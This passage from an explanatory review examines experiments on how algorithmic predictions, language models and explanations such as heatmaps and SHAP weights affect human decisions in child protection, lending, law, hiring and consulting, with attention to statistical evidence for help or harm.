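Grimon and Mills had no data on the workers' characteristics, so they could not test whether newer staff benefited more. They describe child protection agencies in general as relying on "workers with limited experience and high turnover", but we can't infer from this who made the better decisions in their trial. About 170 people took part, in teams that always included at least one supervisor, and the supervisor typically looked up the score.

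The result for complex referrals therefore applies to mixed teams. A newcomer on such a team can rely on someone else to know which questions are worth asking once the history has been dealt with. On her own, she may not know how to use the time she has saved. The newest IT workers in India returned the more difficult tickets even though their tool was usually right, which suggests that a helpful prediction isn't enough when a novice can't do the rest of the task.

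Team size offers only weak evidence on whether the prediction helps more in simple or complex cases. In Grimon and Mills's study, the benefits looked somewhat larger in larger teams, but the difference could have been due to chance, and they did not assign team size at random.

### Credit scores and large loans

*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) measured effort more directly, in a trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes small loans to small businesses. Most applicants have no audited accounts, so a loan officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee made up of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then reviews the application. If the committee can't decide, it refers the application to a regional manager or sends the loan officer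 to collect more information.

The bank had a new credit score that estimated the chance of default from information already in the application. In eight branches over four months, a research assistant sat in on the meetings and used a random number generator to assign each application to one of three groups. The committee saw no score for 335 applications and saw the score straight away for 563. For the other 523, it had to make a provisional decision first, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterwards.

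Without scores, committees reached a decision on 89 percent of applications. Scores in either form raised this by 4.6 percentage points, which cut the share left undecided by about two-fifths. Committees with scores also spent about 45 seconds longer on each application, on top of an average of 4.7 minutes. Having scores therefore increased the committees' effort, whereas Dell'Acqua's recruiters had less reason to make an effort when their algorithm was better.

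Paravisini and Schoar give two reasons for thinking that the extra effort went into difficult applications. The first is that scores made no clear difference at the 25th percentile of review time, but added about 26 seconds at the median and 40 seconds at the 75th percentile. However, the applications that took longest to review with a score may not be the ones that would have taken longest without one.

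The second reason is loan size. In the group without scores, applications that the committee decided on were for about $1,440 on average, while undecided ones were for about $2,480. The undecided applicants were no riskier on average, at least according to the score. In the paper's graphs, scores increase both decisions and review time more for large loans than for small ones. However, when the researchers tested whether these effects grew with loan size, the result was not statistically significant. They argue that the test would easily miss the pattern because it is not a straight line.

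The abstract of an earlier version, *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013), made the stronger claim that scores significantly increase effort and output on applications that are difficult to evaluate. Given the test reported in the later version, it is safer to say that scores increased effort overall and that the added effort probably went mostly to the harder applications.

"Difficult" also has an unusual meaning here. Committee members' bonuses fall when loans default, and they fall further for larger loans. A large application may therefore be hard because it takes more thought, because it puts more of the members' pay at risk, or because a mistake would be more embarrassing. Paravisini and Schoar deliberately leave this open. The difference matters because a prediction could help members think through a complicated application, or it could make them less afraid to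 approve it.

### Deciding before the score appears

The provisional decisions suggest that fear, or something like it, was involved. Committees that were about to see a score were 3.9 percentage points more likely to reach a decision than committees that would not see one, and the difference rose to 5.2 points after they saw it. About three-quarters of the effect therefore appeared before committees saw the score, and they rarely changed their provisional decisions afterwards.

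Paravisini and Schoar conclude that scores worked mainly by changing incentives. A member who knows a score is coming may be less inclined to exaggerate a friend's reliability. She may also be more willing to approve a large loan if she expects that she could cite the score if the borrower defaults. This resembles Albright's explanation of why judges followed lenient recommendations, except that here the prediction had an effect before anyone could follow it.

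A simpler explanation could account for some of the 3.9 points. Provisional decisions are easier to make because they aren't binding, and the committees without scores could only make binding ones. A fourth group that made provisional decisions but never saw a score would have tested this. It can't explain the whole effect of scores, because the committees that saw the score straight away, with no provisional decision, also decided more often.

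The difference between applications with and without scores was about 8 percentage points in the first month and had disappeared by the third. Paravisini and Schoar believe that committee members had learned to work out the score from the file, in which case the average of 4.6 points understates the true effect. But the committees may just have become more decisive in general, without learning anything about which borrowers repay.

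Committees with scores referred about half as many applications to regional managers, who are more skilled and experienced than committee members. This saves the bank money because a regional manager's basic wage is at least four times a loan officer's. In an agency with many novices, fewer referrals could be a warning sign if the novices make poor decisions on the cases they no longer refer.

The default rate on the bank's loans after 12 months was 1.6 percentage points lower with scores, a difference well within the range of chance. Compared with similar branches outside the trial, the rate fell by 1.2 points, which was significant only at the 10 percent level. But these averages are a weak test of the decisions that matter most, because scores led to only about 50 additional decisions (4.6 percent of the 1,086 applications with a score). Even if many of those loans had failed, the overall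 default rate would hardly have changed.

### Why more reliance is not more benefit

People may rely more on an algorithm in complex cases without being helped more by it. In three online experiments, published in 2021 as *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence as a task becomes more difficult*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson asked participants to estimate the number of people in photographs, then showed them advice attributed to an algorithm or to other people. As the task became harder, participants relied more on the algorithm's advice relative to the advice from other people.

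This is sensible behaviour for someone who knows that she is bad at counting crowds. But it doesn't follow that the advice helps more with hard photographs. Suppose that a person adopts the machine's answer in a share w of cases and otherwise uses her own. If she is no better than chance at choosing when to adopt it, her accuracy is

A = a + w(q − a)

where a is her accuracy alone and q is the machine's accuracy. Reliance, w, only multiplies the gap between the two. With invented numbers:

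| | Her accuracy alone (a) | Machine's accuracy (q) | Reliance (w) | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cases | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.3 | +3 points |
| Complex cases, machine still good | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.6 | +12 points |
| Complex cases, machine worse than she is | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.6 | −6 points |

The novice relies on the algorithm's prediction twice as much in complex cases as in simple ones in both of the last two rows of the table. This extra reliance makes her gain four times as large in one row and turns it into a loss in the other.

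The child protection trial shows that a prediction can help without more reliance on it, at least if reliance means investigating the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that children outside this group would have been no worse off without the investigations they received. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the children would have done no better than they did with teams that were free to disregard the score.

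A less drastic rule would require an investigation only for children with the top score of 20. When teams had no access to scores, the children with a score of 20 whom they left uninvestigated later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so a rule might have protected them. When teams had access to scores, the harm to such children was only about 0.1 standard deviations above average (p = 0.07 for the difference). The teams had already made most of the possible improvement by choosing better among high-scoring children, so forcing them to follow the score would have added investigations for little gain.

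### Law students and demanding tasks

The question changes with language models, because they can also attempt the complex part of the work. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools on six legal tasks. One was o1-preview, an early OpenAI "reasoning model", which works through a problem before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a legal product that bases its answers on documents it retrieves from a database of legal sources. According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work*, an article by one of the researchers, the trial was randomised and the participants were upper-level law students, who had some legal training but were novices compared with practising lawyers. Empirical Economics of AI's catalogue entry, *Schwarcz AI-Powered Lawyering 2025*, lists 127 participants, though the site warns that it may contain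 errors.

The tools raised productivity by a statistically significant 50 to 130 percent in five of the six tasks. At the same quality of work, a student with a 50 percent gain would finish in two-thirds of the time, and one with a 130 percent gain in less than half. Schwarcz and colleagues report that the tools did especially well in complex tasks, such as drafting persuasive letters and analysing complaints.

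This appears to agree with the child protection trial, but complexity here describes a type of task rather than a case within it. A persuasive letter differs from other legal work in many ways besides complexity. For instance, it calls for fluent prose, which language models produce quickly and many students don't. To isolate complexity, the researchers would have to compare a letter about a straightforward dispute with a letter about a complex one.

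Nielsen and colleagues also gave law students complaints to analyse, but providing one-sentence summaries made no difference to the speed or quality of the students' work. A tool that can draft the analysis removes far more of the work than one that only summarises the document. The benefit in complex tasks may therefore depend more on how much of the task the tool can do than on how hard the task is.

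Schwarcz and colleagues also found that o1-preview improved the analytical depth of the students' work. Depth is a closer measure of reasoning than speed, but as in the merchandising trial, the analysis may not be the student's own.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* notes that earlier models sometimes invented cases and facts, which can undermine legal judgment, particularly in complex tasks. Vincent AI did not increase the number of these inventions. This is valuable for novices, who may not recognise that a plausible case doesn't exist, and whose supervisors may check the argument but not every citation.

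### When the machine leaves the complex part alone

In all of these experiments, the prediction seems to have helped most in complex cases. But "complex" meant quite different things from one experiment to another, and none of them establishes whether the predictions were as accurate in complex cases as in simple ones.

| What made it complex | What the machine's help changed | Machine's accuracy in the complex cases |
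|---|---|---|
| Child protection team was uncertain or took a long time | Less harm to children, nearly all of it in these referrals | Not measured separately |
| Child had recently been in hospital | Less harm to children, nearly all of it in these referrals | Not measured separately |
| Loan was large or slow to review | More decisions and more time spent, probably mostly here | Good for loans overall, no separate figure for large ones |
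| Legal task was demanding | Large productivity gains and deeper analysis | Hard to separate from the student's own work |

Grimon and Mills report that when the model behind the scores compares a child the agency later removes from home with one it doesn't, it ranks the removed child as riskier 76 percent of the time. They checked that the scores predicted harm within groups defined by race, gender and income, but they didn't check simple and complex referrals separately. If the scores were just as accurate in complex referrals, the teams may have benefited there because they needed more help. If the scores were less accurate there, the benefit is more impressive and must have come from how the teams used the rest of the information.

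The score may have held up reasonably well because it doesn't use information from the current call. A vague or contradictory allegation makes the team's decision harder and can make the history less relevant, but it can't make the score a less accurate summary of that history. The credit score is more vulnerable because it relies on the same loan officer's notes that the committee has to interpret. If the officer has misjudged a restaurant's sales, the error will mislead the committee and distort the score.

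A tool that recommends what to do about the whole case lacks this protection because it has to handle the complexity itself. In one experiment, consultants who used a language model on a business problem chosen to be beyond the model's abilities were less likely to get the right answer than those who worked without it. The result of the Colorado trial is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the agency replaced its score with a recommendation on whether to investigate, even one from a more capable model.

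An agency that already has a score could find out fairly cheaply whether the score is less accurate in complex cases. Experienced staff could rate the difficulty of several thousand old referrals without seeing the scores or outcomes, and the agency could then compare the score's accuracy in the easy and difficult ones. This would give it an estimate of q for each kind of case before new caseworkers started using the score.

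## When does a recommendation that helps begin to harm?

An agency that finds its score is much less accurate in complex referrals still doesn't know whether caseworkers decide worse there with the score than without it. They might ignore the score in those referrals, or it might still help them, but less. Showing that a score harms decisions takes more evidence than showing that it helps less, and several well-known results about harmful AI advice provide that evidence only in part or not at all.

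### What would prove a reversal

Suppose researchers randomly decide who sees a recommendation and who gets a complex task, then score everyone's decisions. They can fit this regression to the scores:

Y = b0 + b1·T + b2·C + b3·T·C

Y is the score for the decision. T is 1 for people who see a recommendation and 0 for everyone else, and C is 1 for a complex task and 0 for a simple one. People working alone score b0 on average in simple tasks and b0 + b2 in complex ones. The recommendation changes the score by b1 in simple tasks and by b1 + b3 in complex ones, so b3 is the difference between the two effects.

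For a sign reversal, b1 and b1 + b3 must have opposite signs, and each must be clearly different from zero. A clearly negative b3 is not enough. For example, if b1 is +0.30 standard deviations and b3 is −0.45, the estimated effect in complex tasks is −0.15, which looks like harm. But with a standard error of 0.10, the 95 percent confidence interval for that effect runs from about −0.35 to +0.05, which includes no effect and a small benefit.

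In the same invented trial, the interaction, b3, could still be highly significant. If different people do the simple and complex tasks, and both effects have a standard error of 0.10, then b3 has a standard error of about 0.14 and is more than three standard errors from zero. This would show that the recommendation helps less in complex tasks, but not that it does harm there.

Estimating the effect of a recommendation with a standard error of 0.10 requires about 200 people with the recommendation and 200 without, for each kind of task. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true harm of 0.15, the researchers would need about 700 in each group, or 1,400 people on complex tasks alone. A benefit of 0.30 would need only about 350 people in total, because halving an effect quadruples the sample required. Showing a reversal also requires detecting both the benefit and the harm. If each has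 an 80 percent chance of being detected and the two results are independent, the chance of detecting both is only 64 percent.

Estimated effects with opposite signs in two subgroups are, by themselves, weak evidence that a recommendation helps one and harms the other. Even if the recommendation had no effect on anyone, the estimates for two separate subgroups would have opposite signs about half the time, so a researcher who compares enough subgroups will find some apparent reversals.

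A ceiling on scores can create a false reversal too. Suppose a tool raises the scores of half its users by 2 points on a ten-point test and lowers the other half's by 1 point, whatever the task. On a complex task where everyone would score 5 alone, the average rises by half a point. On a simple task where everyone would score 10 alone, the first half can't score any higher and the other half drop to 9, so the average falls by half a point. The tool seems to help with complex tasks and harm simple ones, even though its underlying effect on each person is the same. Researchers can guard against this by using tests on which few people get full marks.

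### A more accurate machine

In Dell'Acqua's effort model, a better machine can lower accuracy because people stop checking it. Dell'Acqua tested this with 181 freelance recruiters, who charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from an international survey that tested adults' maths, so each had a right answer.

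One group of recruiters had no machine. The others had one that was right about 75 percent, 85 percent or more than 99 percent of the time, and their instructions told them how accurate it was. The recruiters judged four applications alone and then eight with their assigned machine, and learned after each whether they had been right. Only the remaining 32 applications counted. The table adds Dell'Acqua's estimated effects to the averages for recruiters without a machine.

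| | No machine | 75% machine | 85% machine | Near-perfect machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Made the right decision | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Confidence-weighted score (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |

On the confidence-weighted score, a decision made with extreme confidence gets 10 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. A hesitant decision gets 6 if it is right and 5 if it is wrong.

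None of the machines made recruiters less accurate than those who worked alone, so this is not a case of help turning into harm. The claim is that the 85 percent machine helped less than the 75 percent one. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The gap in the confidence-weighted score is borderline (p = 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments). So the evidence that a better machine led to worse results comes mostly from recruiters' confidence rather than their choices of whom to interview.

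The result for effort is firmer. Recruiters with the 85 percent machine spent 11 seconds less on each application than those with the 75 percent machine, although it isn't clear that they clicked on fewer sections. But recruiters without a machine also took only 20 seconds, when in Dell'Acqua's model they should have made the most effort because they had nothing to rely on. The weaker machine therefore seems more likely to have increased effort than the better one to have reduced it, perhaps because recruiters only half trusted its recommendations and so questioned them.

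Jason Collins (2024) objects in the blog post *Human-AI collaboration* that the recruiters would have done better by copying the machine. It would have been right 85 percent of the time on its own, while the recruiters who used it were right about 74 percent of the time. Collins concludes that people should not be doing simple prediction tasks like this one at all.

The paper's figures support the comparison and roughly explain the 11-point loss. The recruiters rejected about 26 percent of the better machine's recommendations. To end up at 74.4 percent, they must have rejected correct recommendations on about 18 percent of applications and wrong ones on about 8 percent. They followed about half of the machine's wrong recommendations, so some may have been inattentive. But far more of their errors came from rejecting correct recommendations than from following wrong ones.

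(In one sentence Collins writes that the recruiters with the "bad AI" would have reached 85 percent by doing nothing. That is a slip, because their machine was right only 75 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as they were.)

For the weaker machine, the same calculation implies that users caught about 24 of every 25 mistakes it made but also rejected almost a third of its correct recommendations. That seems unlikely for people who got 72 percent right alone, especially since their instructions described the mistakes as close calls. The machine may have been less than 75 percent accurate on the 32 applications that counted, or the measure of whether users followed its recommendations may be more complicated than it looks.

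Collins's conclusion follows for this task because the applications and the machines used data from the same survey, and the recruiters had little to add. It doesn't apply to a caseworker who has heard the teacher's account when the machine lacks that information.

Collins also writes that the preregistration, the plan filed before the experiment, emphasised the confidence measure over the interview decision, though he says he could not check this because the plan was under embargo. Dell'Acqua's paper describes both measures as preregistered and treats both as main outcomes. This weakens the borderline result, because two main outcomes give two chances of a lucky result, and a standard correction would require a p-value below 0.025.

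The recruiters may also have been reacting to the wording of their instructions as much as to the machines' accuracy. Collins points out that the instructions praised the better machine more warmly, saying it made "a few mistakes" instead of "some mistakes". Practice would hardly have corrected a false impression, since over eight applications one machine would be right about seven times and the other about six. Collins suspects that the difference in accuracy would not replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time, which seems about right given the numbers.

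### The worker's experience

Dell'Acqua also compared recruiters who said they had considerable experience in hiring with those who did not. The figures below are again estimated shares of right decisions.

| | No machine | 75% machine | 85% machine | Near-perfect machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 69.9% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 86.7% |
| More experienced | 73.2% | 76.3% | 74.2% | 84.1% |

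The experienced recruiters made more correct decisions than the less experienced ones with no machine and with both imperfect machines, but fewer with the near-perfect one. Dell'Acqua attributes this to their being more likely to think for themselves, which helps when the machine is often wrong and hurts when it almost never is. Dell'Acqua writes that they also did worse than the less experienced with the 85 percent machine, but they still made slightly more correct decisions with it. Only their gain over recruiters without a machine was smaller, at 1.0 point compared with 2.5.

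Less experienced recruiters gained about two points when moving from the 75 percent machine to the 85 percent one, while more experienced recruiters lost about two, but the evidence is too weak to establish a reversal. Only 49 of the recruiters in the analysis counted as less experienced, or about a dozen per group. The largest difference between less and more experienced recruiters in what a machine added was 5.9 points, for the near-perfect machine, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the margin of error at more than 7 points either way. Recruiters also rated their own experience after finishing the task, which could have influenced their answers. All of them had worked in hiring for at least a year, so even the less experienced were not beginners.

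The IT support experiment in India is better evidence. The tool harmed the newest workers and helped those with six to nine years' experience, and both effects were statistically significant, which meets the standard for a reversal. But Allen and Choudhury could not assign experience at random, and counting handed-back tickets as failures probably exaggerated the harm.

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with language models that had opposite results for weak and strong performers. Choi and Schwarcz found that AI assistance helped the weakest students enormously on law school exams, while the strongest students did worse with it. Otis and colleagues found that among small business owners in Kenya, strong performers benefited from AI-generated advice and weak ones tended to do worse.

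Both results fit the idea that weaker performers gain most when they can use advice without having to judge it. A law student can hand in a competent answer she doesn't fully understand, but a shop owner has to work out which suggestions suit her shop. A new caseworker's job is much more like the shop owner's.

### The task

Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The consultants were early in their careers but not typical novices, since the firm hires about 1 percent of applicants. The researchers randomly gave each consultant one of two assignments. For each assignment, some consultants worked alone, some could use GPT-4 (an OpenAI language model), and some had GPT-4 plus a short introduction to writing good prompts.

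In the first assignment, 385 consultants answered up to 18 questions about inventing and launching a new shoe. Human graders scored the answers from 1 to 10, and consultants without GPT-4 averaged 4.4. Access to GPT-4 raised the average by 1.3 points, or by 1.5 when consultants also received the introduction. Consultants with GPT-4 also finished about 12 percent more questions and worked about 25 percent faster.

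Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026) reports that consultants in the bottom half by initial skill improved by 31 percent and those in the top half by 11 percent. These figures compare how consultants did alone on an earlier task with how they did on the main task using GPT-4, so part of the bottom half's gain is probably recovery from an unusually poor performance on the first task.

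In the second assignment, 373 consultants had to advise a company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet appeared to contain everything they needed, but notes from interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. Of those who worked alone, 84.5 percent picked the right brand, compared with 70.6 percent of those who had GPT-4 and 60 percent of those who had both GPT-4 and the introduction. Harvard Business School attributes the drop to consultants who trusted GPT-4's analysis of the numbers and chose the wrong brand as a result.

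The introduction to prompting seems to have made consultants more likely to make mistakes, although the difference between the two GPT-4 groups is only borderline significant (p = 0.08). Consultants who received the introduction finished the case about 11 minutes sooner than those who worked without GPT-4, who took 38 minutes. Those who used GPT-4 without the introduction finished about 7 minutes sooner. Perhaps learning how to prompt GPT-4 made consultants more confident that it was working well.

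The two main effects are large, clearly different from zero, and opposite in direction. No single regression can establish the reversal, though, because the researchers measured graded quality in one assignment and right answers in the other. They also designed the brand case so that GPT-4 would give the wrong answer if someone simply pasted in the materials, and revised it several times until they were satisfied. The experiment therefore shows that a capable model can lead bright, well-paid people into mistakes they would not have made alone, but it can't show how often that happens in ordinary work, where nobody has chosen cases to make the model fail.

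The researchers designed both assignments to be about equally complex for a consultant, so complexity doesn't explain the harm GPT-4 did in the brand case either. They call the boundary between what the model can and can't do a "jagged frontier", meaning that two tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. In the regression, C marks a task that the model gets wrong, not one that people find demanding. If a supervisor told new staff to distrust the model in difficult cases, the staff would therefore miss many of its mistakes and reject some of its best advice.

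The experiment used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, and the range of tasks that models can do well has grown a lot since. The researchers write that a new model may bring any given task within reach. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone had GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, read research papers and extract their statistics. When a model from another company rechecked 30 of the papers, it found no errors in the extracted averages, standard deviations or sample sizes. Matching text with tables of numbers is fairly similar to what GPT-4 failed to do in the brand case, and a current model might well solve that case outright.

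The drop of 14 to 25 points is therefore a poor estimate of how today's models would affect performance on the same case. Consultants with a better model would less often encounter tasks it can't do well, but they would also have less reason to check its answers and less practice at noticing when a task was beyond it.

### What the researchers measured

In the brand case, whether GPT-4 helped or harmed also depends on the outcome measured. Graders who weren't told which brand was right rated how clear, persuasive and coherent each recommendation was, from 1 to 10. Consultants who worked alone averaged 5.9, those with GPT-4 averaged 6.9, and those with GPT-4 and the introduction averaged 7.3. GPT-4 made the consultants' answers less accurate but their arguments more convincing. This reversal is easier to interpret than the one between the two assignments, because only the measure changes.

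Wrong recommendations also scored higher with GPT-4, at roughly 7 compared with 5.3 without it. Right recommendations from people who worked alone scored about 6. The gain for wrong recommendations is a little uncertain, because only about 20 consultants got the case wrong without GPT-4, and those who got it wrong with GPT-4 included people who would have been right alone and who may simply write better. Still, a manager who judged these recommendations by how well they were argued would often have preferred a wrong one.

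Supervisors often check novices' work by reading the reasons they give. If a new caseworker writes a muddled note, her supervisor has a cue to ask questions. A language model can make the note clear without correcting the underlying mistake, which is a serious problem because the supervisor then loses that cue.

The choice of comparison can change the sign too. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which did not involve language models that generate text. People with a machine did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the machine, by 0.23. (This second figure may be slightly too gloomy. Picking the better of two noisy scores tends to pick one that was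 partly lucky.)

The right comparison depends on what the organisation could do instead. If a company could let the machine decide, it should compare the decisions of people who see the recommendation with those of the machine alone. A child-protection agency that has to leave the decision to a person should mostly compare people's decisions with and without the recommendation.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found that the effect of combining people with a machine seems to reverse depending on which performs better alone. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did worse than the machine alone by 0.54 when the machine was better. Both confidence intervals exclude zero, and the difference between the two effects is highly significant.

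Much of this reversal, however, comes from a change in the baseline, because the combination is compared with whichever of the person or the machine does better alone. Compared with the person alone, the combination does better by about 0.46 when the person is the stronger of the two and by about 0.74 when the machine is, so on average the machine's help did not harm the people who used it in either situation.

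One set of experiments in the analysis shows how this works. Participants from the same pool did two tasks with the same screen layout and a machine that was right 73 percent of the time in each:

| | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the machine's help, people scored 14 points higher on the hotel reviews and 9 points higher on the birds. They would have done even better on the reviews by copying the machine. On the birds, people with its help scored 17 points higher than the machine alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. Novices will more often resemble the people who judged the hotel reviews, with much to gain from the machine but little idea when to overrule it.

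The type of task also made a difference. When people chose between fixed options, the combination of person and algorithm fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text, it came out 0.19 ahead. The difference between the two types of task is significant, but the interval for creative tasks runs from −0.09 to +0.48. As in the invented trial, there is good evidence that the two effects differ, but not enough to show that the effect reverses and becomes positive for creative tasks.

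The 2026 analysis covers only generative AI and is much larger, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. AI agents did almost all of the searching, reading and calculating, and the researchers checked little of this work. The averages are similar, with people using AI ahead of people alone by 0.53 but behind the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. Small experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that 0.53 is too high. Only 171 of the results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone.

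In the newer analysis, people with AI did much better than people alone when the AI was better than the person, but not when the person was better than the AI. In the older experiments, even people who were better than the AI gained from it. Vaccaro and colleagues treat such comparisons as exploratory because they made many of them and the experiments differ in other ways. If the pattern is real, a novice could gain from a language model in her first year but get little from the same model once she outperforms it.

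Neither average shows whether recommendations that help with simple tasks begin to harm decisions as tasks become more complex. The 2024 analysis did not compare tasks by complexity. To find out, researchers could have people who haven't seen the results rate the complexity of the tasks in these experiments, then compare complex tasks where the machine did well alone with complex tasks where it did badly.

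## Does an explanation from the machine improve the novice's own reasoning?

An agency may give its staff an explanation with each prediction, hoping they will notice the wrong ones. A good explanation might also teach a new caseworker which parts of a file deserve attention. But it might instead make her more willing to agree with the prediction, so that she thinks less for herself than she would with only a score.

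The accounting formula can separate these effects. An explanation that helps the novice check the prediction raises s, her accuracy when the machine is wrong, without lowering r, her accuracy when it is right. An explanation that only persuades her raises r and lowers s, because she agrees more often whether or not the machine is right. Persuasion still raises overall accuracy if the machine is right often enough, so higher overall accuracy doesn't show that the explanation helped her check.

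Researchers have mostly tested three kinds of explanation. Highlighting marks the part of the evidence behind the prediction, such as a spot on an X-ray. Factor weights show how much each fact raised or lowered the prediction. A written argument gives reasons in sentences, and a language model now usually writes it.

### A path through a maze

Maze experiments provide some of the best evidence that explanations can help people with no special knowledge. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) asked people recruited online to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and this path went through a wall whenever the suggestion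 was wrong.

In the first study (340 participants), highlighting the path made no clear difference to over-reliance in small (10 by 10 squares) or medium (25 by 25) mazes. In large mazes (50 by 50), people who saw the highlighted path followed fewer wrong suggestions.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this by the effort that checking takes. Their account is much like the earlier rule that a person checks when V(1 − q)d > c. If q = 0.8, V = 100 and d = 0.9, checking is worth 18. In a small maze, the effort c might be 5 without the path and 3 with it, so people check either way. In a large maze, it might be 40 without the path and 10 with it, so people check only when they can see the path.

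The numbers here are invented, but the researchers tested several of the account's predictions. One is that an explanation that is hard to follow shouldn't help, because it leaves c high. When they replaced the highlighted path with written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), people followed wrong suggestions as often as with no explanation. Another is that a higher reward should make people check more. In large mazes, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. This suggests that people were weighing up whether to check, not simply anchoring.

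The researchers also made the AI's errors as obvious as they could by turning the path blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. The group was very small and each person faced only about three wrong suggestions, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they can see is wrong.

This account may explain why many earlier experiments found that explanations didn't reduce over-reliance. In a reading comprehension test, for example, reading the AI's explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage.

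However, a maze path is an unusual explanation because it can prove the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the exit is right. Few explanations at work can prove the answer like this. A caseworker can confirm an explanation's claim that a family has four earlier reports and still not know whether the child is in danger. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people with AI advice do better than both the AI alone and people alone.

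Large mazes are also hard only because they are long. They contain no missing or ambiguous information, so the result may not apply to files that are hard for those reasons. Someone who follows a highlighted line and looks for walls is checking the machine's reasoning rather than solving the maze herself. She makes fewer mistakes, but her own reasoning may be no better than before.

### Heatmaps on electronics and X-rays

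*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested highlighting on real inspection tasks. At a Siemens factory, a whole shift of workers (48, judging by the totals) each checked 200 images of electronic products for defects. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Everyone saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each image, and a random half also saw a heatmap colouring the areas that mattered most to the score.

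| | Factory, score only | Factory, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right predictions | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Overruled wrong predictions | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |

(Balanced accuracy is the average of a person's accuracy on images with a problem and on images without one.)

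In the factory, the heatmap improved both r and s, as an explanation should if it helps people check the machine. Workers took about five seconds per image with or without it, so they checked better without taking longer. The machine was wrong on at most about 14 of the 200 images, but the rise in how often workers overruled its errors is still unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

Among the radiologists, r rose and s fell, which looks more like persuasion. The seven-point fall in s could be due to chance, since each radiologist saw only a few wrong predictions. If both changes are real, the heatmap adds 9.7 points to accuracy when the machine is right and subtracts 6.9 when it is wrong. It therefore improves overall accuracy as long as the machine is right more than about 42 percent of the time, and the machine was right well above that rate. A hospital could reasonably want the heatmap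 to improve accuracy, but it shouldn't assume that the heatmap helps radiologists catch the machine's errors.

The radiologists found 90.4 percent of the lesions with or without the heatmap. They improved only on healthy lungs, where false alarms fell from about 32 to 23 percent. Perhaps seeing an X-ray with nothing suspicious coloured in reassured them.

A highlighted spot was easier to check in the factory task than on a chest X-ray. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless product beside each image, so they could compare the two and see whether a component was missing. No such reference exists for a chest X-ray, because every patient's chest is different. Whoever reads the X-ray still has to do the hard part of the job, which is deciding whether the highlighted shadow is a lesion.

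Both groups did this kind of work for a living, so the experiments don't show how novices would respond. If the account above is right, a new factory worker should benefit from the heatmap almost immediately, while a trainee radiologist might become easier to mislead. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that a study of primary care physicians and lay people judging skin images also found signs that explanations can sometimes do more harm than good.

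### The weight of each factor

SHAP is a common way to explain a score based on several hundred facts, where there is no single spot to highlight. It uses a rule from game theory to divide the score among those facts. The rule adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score.

Suppose a model's average prediction is a 10 percent chance of removal. It predicts 30 percent if it knows only that the family has four earlier reports, 14 percent if it knows only that the child is under two, and 40 percent if it knows both. Adding the reports first raises the prediction by 20 points, and adding them after the age raises it by 26, so their weight is the average of the two, 23. By the same method, the weight of the child's age is 7. The two weights add up to 30 points, the difference between the prediction for this child and the average prediction.

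The caseworker can use these weights to check the inputs. If two of the four reports were about a different family, she knows the score is too high and roughly why. Seeing the weights would also have corrected the caseworkers in Douglas County who wrongly assumed that a parent's criminal record raised the score. But she can't tell whether four reports deserve 23 points or 10, so she can't check the model's reasoning the way someone can check a path through a maze.

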